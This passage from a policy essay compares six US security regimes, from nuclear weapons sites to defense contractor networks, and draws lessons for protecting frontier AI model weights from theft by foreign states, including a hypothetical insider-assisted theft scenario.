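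| Regime | Who names the adversary | What triggers coverage | Who vets people | Who approves the plan | Who tests it | Who responds to an attack | Who pays | What ends the regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons sites | DOE, in a secret baseline | Nuclear material at a DOE site | DOE | DOE | Contractor and DOE, with mock attacks | Contractor's guards | DOE | DOE moves the material away |
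| Chemical plants (CFATS) | Nobody; DHS supplied scenarios | Amount of a listed chemical, then DHS's ranking | Company; CISA for terrorist ties | CISA | CISA inspectors, without mock attacks | Company staff and local police | Company; CISA for watchlist checks | Congress lets the law expire |
| Pathogen laboratories | Nobody; each laboratory assesses its risks | Possession of a listed agent | FBI for records; employer for conduct (Tier 1) | CDC or Agriculture Department | The same agency's inspectors | Guards or local police | Laboratory | Officials delist the agent, or the laboratory gives it up |
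| Facility clearances | Nobody; officials grade the damage instead | A need for classified information, and a sponsor | DCSA | DCSA, for storage and computers | Company and DCSA reviewers | Company; FBI for espionage | Company, partly through contract prices | The need for secrets ends, or DCSA revokes the clearance |
| SCIFs | Intelligence officials, by implication | A need to hold SCI, and a sponsor | Government | Agency's accrediting official | Agency inspectors; staff for alarms | Guards or police | Contractor or agency | Agency withdraws accreditation |
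| Contractor networks (CMMC) | Nobody at Levels 1 and 2; NIST in outline at Level 3 | A contract involving nonpublic government information | Company | Nobody in advance | Company; government assessors for a few | Company's technical staff | Company, partly through contract prices | The contract ends |

At weapons sites, chemical plants and laboratories, operators have security duties because they hold certain material, and they can normally end those duties only by giving the material up. In the other three regimes, the duties apply because a contractor does government work. A contractor that stops generally has to give up the government's secrets too, so it has little left to protect. An AI developer that stopped working for the government would still have its model weights to protect.

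### What the state keeps

Governments are least willing to give up jobs that require secret information. Officials do at least part of the vetting in every regime except CMMC, because employers can't search intelligence files. Describing the attacker takes similar information, but among the six regimes only DOE writes a full description and requires operators to defeat the attacker described.

Civilian nuclear power shows one way to share such a description with private companies. The public regulation lists the kinds of attack, while restricted "adversary characteristics documents" give licensees details such as specific weapons. In its 2007 rule, the NRC said it could update these documents after a threat review without changing the regulation, as long as the new details stayed within the regulation's wording. Critics called this secret rulemaking. The agency replied that the documents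 were only guidance and that the public text contained every legal requirement.

An AI regulator could work the same way. It could publish a rule that developers must stop OC4 attackers, then tell the developers' cleared security staff which intelligence services are trying to steal weights and how. Officials could update those details in days, and the public would still know how strong an attacker developers had to stop.

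The state also has soldiers and federal agents, but none of the six regimes stations them as guards at a private operator's site. Even nuclear weapons sites rely on contractors' guards. Some commenters on the proposed version of NRC's 2007 rule wanted federal guards at reactors. NRC replied that it had no power to provide them and did not want them. It argued that federal guards and plant employees would share responsibility for reactor safety during an attack but answer to different bosses.

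The NRC's 2026 proposal would shift some of the fighting from reactor owners to the police. Owners must currently have at least ten armed responders. The proposal would drop that minimum and let owners rely partly or entirely on law enforcement or other off-site forces, though owners would need the Commission's approval to rely on them entirely. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that local police have competing priorities, may arrive late, and lack the training and resources to stop modern terrorists. Stronger barriers could give police more time to arrive, as they do under the pathogen rules, but wouldn't improve their training or resources.

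The most urgent response to a theft at an AI developer is to cut the connection, which the developer's own staff can do far faster than any police force. However, US law generally forbids a company from breaking into a foreign hacker's computer, even to delete its own stolen files. The government can try to delete them, but by then the thieves may have made more copies.

### What operators do and who pays

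Operators do the work that requires being on site every day. They repair cameras, read logs and notice when a colleague starts behaving oddly. An inspector who visits once a year can check whether operators do this work but can't do it for them.

Operators usually pay for their own security. Defense contractors can often recover part of the cost through the prices they charge the government, while a chemical company has to recover it from customers who could buy from a competitor. DOE pays for security at its own sites, so its officials had a financial reason to plan for a smaller attacking force.

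The NRC works under the opposite rule. As it acknowledged in 2007, a 1987 court decision bars it from considering cost when it decides how much protection is adequate. It may still consider cost when choosing among ways to meet a requirement. Congress could give an AI regulator the same instruction, so that officials would decide which attackers a developer must stop before they considered cost. However, they might set a level of protection no developer could reach.

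The government could lower developers' security costs without weakening the requirements by supplying services that would be wasteful for each company to develop separately, such as vetting, mock-attack teams and threat reports. This would subsidize rich companies, but only to a limited extent. Developers would still pay for their own buildings, guards and engineers, so they would have a reason to limit the number of people and machines that need protection.

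### Where the split has failed

Operators have been poor judges of their own security. Y-12's contractors gave themselves good ratings before the break-in, and auditors found defense contractors neglecting cybersecurity rules they had promised to follow. Mitch and colleagues describe a similar pattern in health care, where federal officials relied mainly on self-assessments in the early years of the privacy rules. When officials began auditing a sample of organizations, they found widespread violations, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

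Giving the job to the government helps only if the agency has enough people. DCSA can't visit cleared companies as often as it should. The federal program that approves cloud services has been so slow that some agencies used services it hadn't authorized, according to Mitch and colleagues. An overloaded approver can therefore weaken security, because people who tire of waiting go around it.

Other failures happen where responsibility is split between two organizations, as it was between Y-12's plant operator and its guard company. When CFATS expired, chemical companies kept their fences and guards but lost the government's watchlist checks. An AI law should identify the jobs that only one party can do and provide for what happens if that party stops doing them.

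### The attacker beyond the baseline

Every baseline limits how capable an attacker the operator must be able to stop. The residual threat comes from attackers beyond that limit. A defense can also fail against an attacker within it, since no fence or guard force works every time. The NRC's 2026 proposal would replace the promise of "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance." The Commission concluded in 2016 that the two terms mean much the same and that security rules should not require zero risk.

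US nuclear law explicitly exempts reactor licensees from protecting against some attackers. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13, 1967), an applicant for a license to build and run a reactor doesn't have to provide design features or other measures specifically to protect against an attack by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person." The Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts* (10 CFR 52.10) contains the same exemption for other reactor licenses and design approvals.

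The 1967 rule followed concerns that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. It limits what the owner must do, but it doesn't require any part of the government to do the rest.

As worded, the exemption depends on who the attacker is, whereas the design basis threat describes what attackers can do. The NRC addressed this mismatch in 2007, explaining that the exemption was mainly for attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. An attack by a very large domestic gang, for example, could exceed the design basis threat without coming from an enemy of the United States.

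This distinction would matter even more for AI. If Congress copied the 1967 wording, a developer could claim the exemption even if a foreign government stole its model weights by guessing a password. An exemption for AI developers should depend on how sophisticated the attack was, not on who ordered it.

The NRC capped the threat that operators must defend against at the largest adversary a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat. It reasoned that a baseline requiring the most powerful weapons would be unreasonable because private guards can't legally have them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that the scope of the threat should not depend on what private guards can handle, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009.

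Public Citizen identifies a real weakness. A regulator can't infer how strong the attackers are from the strength of the guards, and an attack above the ceiling endangers the public as much as one below it. But a legal duty that nobody can meet doesn't protect the public either. NRC's approach is defensible only if someone other than the operator deals with attackers above the ceiling.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left defense against hijacked aircraft mainly to airport and airline security. For some other attacks, the division of responsibility between plant operators and the government is vague. People commenting on the NRC's 2007 rule asked for a clear line, and the agency answered that such a line was "neither possible nor desirable." It wanted guards, police and federal agencies to plan together and use whatever resources they had. It also expected a plant's guards to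 keep fighting an enemy stronger than the one the rule requires them to defend against, though less effectively.

Shared responsibility makes sense when armed attackers are at the fence, because everyone can see that help is needed. It suits the theft of model weights less well, because the developer may not notice the theft, and federal agencies can't respond to an attack that nobody has reported.

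### Do the six regimes have an equivalent?

None of the six has an explicit exemption like 10 CFR 50.13 in its public rules. Most reach a similar result by defining the operator's duty as a set of measures. An operator that carries out those measures has usually met its duty, even if a stronger attacker defeats them.

CFATS left the largest gap between what operators had to defend against and what attackers could do, because no facility had to be able to defeat any particular attacker. A pathogen laboratory must delay intruders until help arrives, but the rules don't cover intruders who can also defeat the guards. DOE comes closest to dealing with the gap deliberately. Its baseline threat has an upper limit, its site plans record the risk it has accepted, and the government owns whatever the attackers would steal.

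The clearance and SCIF rules are mainly meant to stop foreign intelligence services, so an exemption for attacks by enemies of the United States, like the one nuclear operators have under 50.13, would defeat their purpose. CMMC Level 3 is likewise designed for skilled, well-funded attackers. But a contractor can comply with any of these rules and still lose secrets to a foreign state, whereas the nuclear exemption at least makes the gap in protection public.

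### Two answers for AI developers

If the law required developers to reach SL4, the gap would consist mostly of OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. If it required only SL3, the gap would also include ordinary state operations.

One answer is that the state must cover the gap up to OC5. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, makes the most developed case for this in his proposal for a national program to reach SL5. Mitch and colleagues propose more limited help. The government would rank threats to AI developers higher in the national priorities that guide intelligence collection. Agencies could also prepare versions of secret reports that omit sensitive sources, so that people without clearances could read them. Anthropic has asked for faster clearances and systematic cooperation with intelligence agencies.

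The argument for state cover is that companies can't do this job alone. They don't have spies abroad, can't search intelligence files and can't punish a foreign government. Nuclear industry groups made the same argument when commenting on the proposed version of the 2007 rule, telling the NRC that threats above the baseline were the responsibility of the national defense system.

But national defense covered the gap in reactor security much better than it would cover the gap in AI security. A foreign air force that bombed a Florida reactor would have started a war, and the United States already had a military to deter or fight it. Someone can steal weights quietly in peacetime, and no existing force defends a developer's servers against hackers. An exemption like 10 CFR 50.13 for AI developers would therefore leave the gap open unless Congress also created and funded a program to fill it.

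Even a well-funded program might not protect a model the public can use. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes Nevo as saying there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure attackers can't extract its weights. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do any cognitive task.) Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Nevo contrasts this with cryptography, where decades of attacks have shown that people can use a key 100 million times without revealing it.

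The other answer is that operators should not hold assets they can't protect. AI Frontiers comes close to this position when it warns that building AGI without adequate security amounts to handing it to US adversaries, but it calls for better security, not a ban. The Project On Government Oversight was more direct about nuclear material, which it wanted DOE to remove from sites the department couldn't defend. Anthropic's promise to pause development, which it dropped in 2026, followed the same principle.

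The best objection to this answer is also Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise. If only careful developers stop, careless ones will have the most dangerous models. A law could prevent this within one country by stopping every developer there, but it would not bind developers elsewhere. A foreign state that could no longer steal the model might also build its own, although later and at greater expense.

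DOE could act on this answer because it could move plutonium from one site to a more secure one. The AI equivalent would be to let a developer train a dangerous model only in a facility built for the purpose, or to delay training until such a facility existed. Either rule would affect few people and few models. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the newest model, and that SL5 is necessary only if it is critical to protect a model from top-priority state operations.

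The NRC's 2026 proposal suggests another way to narrow the gap. A reactor would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule if its owner showed that attackers within the design basis threat couldn't cause a release of radiation above set limits, even with no guards or emergency actions to stop them. An AI developer could aim for something similar by storing a retired model in encrypted pieces at separate sites, so that no single theft yielded anything usable. It couldn't do this with a model serving customers, because the chips running the model need the decrypted weights.

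The two answers are compatible if the state helps before the model is trained. Before a large training run, officials could decide whether the developer and the government together could stop the attackers who would want the model. If they couldn't, the run would not start until they could. The disagreement is about what to do when a delay would be harmful, and it depends on whether a stolen model would do more harm. A long delay would be hard to justify for an ordinary commercial model, but much easier for one that could help someone kill thousands of people.

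### One theft under six sets of rules

AI Frontiers describes how a top-level state operation might combine several methods, with hackers attacking a project's computers while spies recruit its staff. Suppose a foreign service pays off the debts of an engineer, a US citizen with a clean record, who maintains the servers that run a developer's best model. In return, he approves a software change that opens an outside connection. The service's hackers use that connection, along with a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, to reach the decrypted weights and copy out two terabytes over 20 days, at 100 gigabytes a day.

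Imagine that each regime in turn covered these weights.

- **Weapons sites.** DOE's baseline assumes that an insider helps the attackers, so nobody could claim to be surprised. DOE, which clears the staff, should have noticed the debts. The contractor should have caught the software change and the traffic, and DOE's testers should have tried the same attack first. DOE would bear the loss as the owner, and the contractor could lose its contract.
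- **Chemical plants.** CISA would have checked the engineer for terrorist ties and correctly found none. The company should have stopped everything else, using a security plan that CISA had approved. If it had followed the plan, it would probably owe no penalty, and the public would bear any harm.
- **Pathogen laboratories.** The FBI would have approved the engineer unless another agency already suspected him. His employer and colleagues had the best chance of noticing a change in his behavior, and the employer should have blocked the copying. It could lose its registration if it had broken the rules. The engineer could go to prison for passing the material to someone unregistered.
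- **Facility clearances.** These rules offer the best chance of stopping the recruitment. DCSA monitors cleared people's finances, and it might know the recruiter from his approaches to other companies. Classified computers normally have no internet connection, so the hackers would also need another way in. The company's senior management official would answer for its failures, and DCSA could revoke its clearance. Mitch and colleagues note that people who intentionally mishandle classified information can go to prison.
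- **SCIFs.** The room would hardly matter, because the engineer may enter it and the hackers never come near it. The accrediting official answers for the room, while other officials answer for the computers inside. Each might be able to show that his own part had worked.
- **Contractor networks.** The company would be responsible for stopping every step. It could meet all 110 requirements and still miss an attack through an unknown flaw. It would have to report the theft once it found out, but it would face a False Claims Act penalty only if it had knowingly misrepresented its security.

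Under all six, the hardest part is linking the recruitment to the intrusion. Counterintelligence officers might know that the service was looking for engineers with debts, while the developer might see an unusual connection. Either clue could seem minor alone. Mitch and colleagues want agencies to tell developers about the methods of foreign campaigns, and developers to report suspicious activity to agencies.

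That exchange has to be fast. SAFE-AI, RAND's proposed law, would give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. If the developer left the connection open for those 72 hours, the hackers would copy another 300 gigabytes, or 15 percent of the weights. The developer should therefore cut the connection first, then call the government immediately.

### Who should answer for the loss

After a theft by a state intelligence service, the developer would have a strong incentive to claim that no company could have stopped it, and officials who had approved its defenses might readily agree. Even the most capable state will use an easy route if it finds one, so the service's overall strength is the wrong test of that claim.

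A better test is whether a required security measure would have stopped the theft if it had been working. In this example, one engineer could approve a dangerous change alone. The National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden's leaks, according to AI Frontiers. If the law had required the same of the developer, the developer should be held responsible for the loss, even though the hackers also used a previously unknown flaw. If every required measure had worked and the theft had still succeeded, the government should be held responsible for setting the baseline too low or leaving the gap uncovered.

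The damage from a theft could exceed what any developer owns. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear reactor owners buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents among themselves, up to a legal limit. A similar pool for AI developers could pay victims, and it would give each company a financial reason to care about its competitors' security. Price-Anderson excludes claims arising from an act of war, so a pool for AI developers would need to cover thefts by foreign states explicitly. Otherwise, insurers might argue over whether a theft counted as an act of war.

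An independent body should investigate a theft from an AI developer, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes without regulating airlines. Otherwise, the agency that approved the developer's security plan would have to decide whether its own approval was a mistake.
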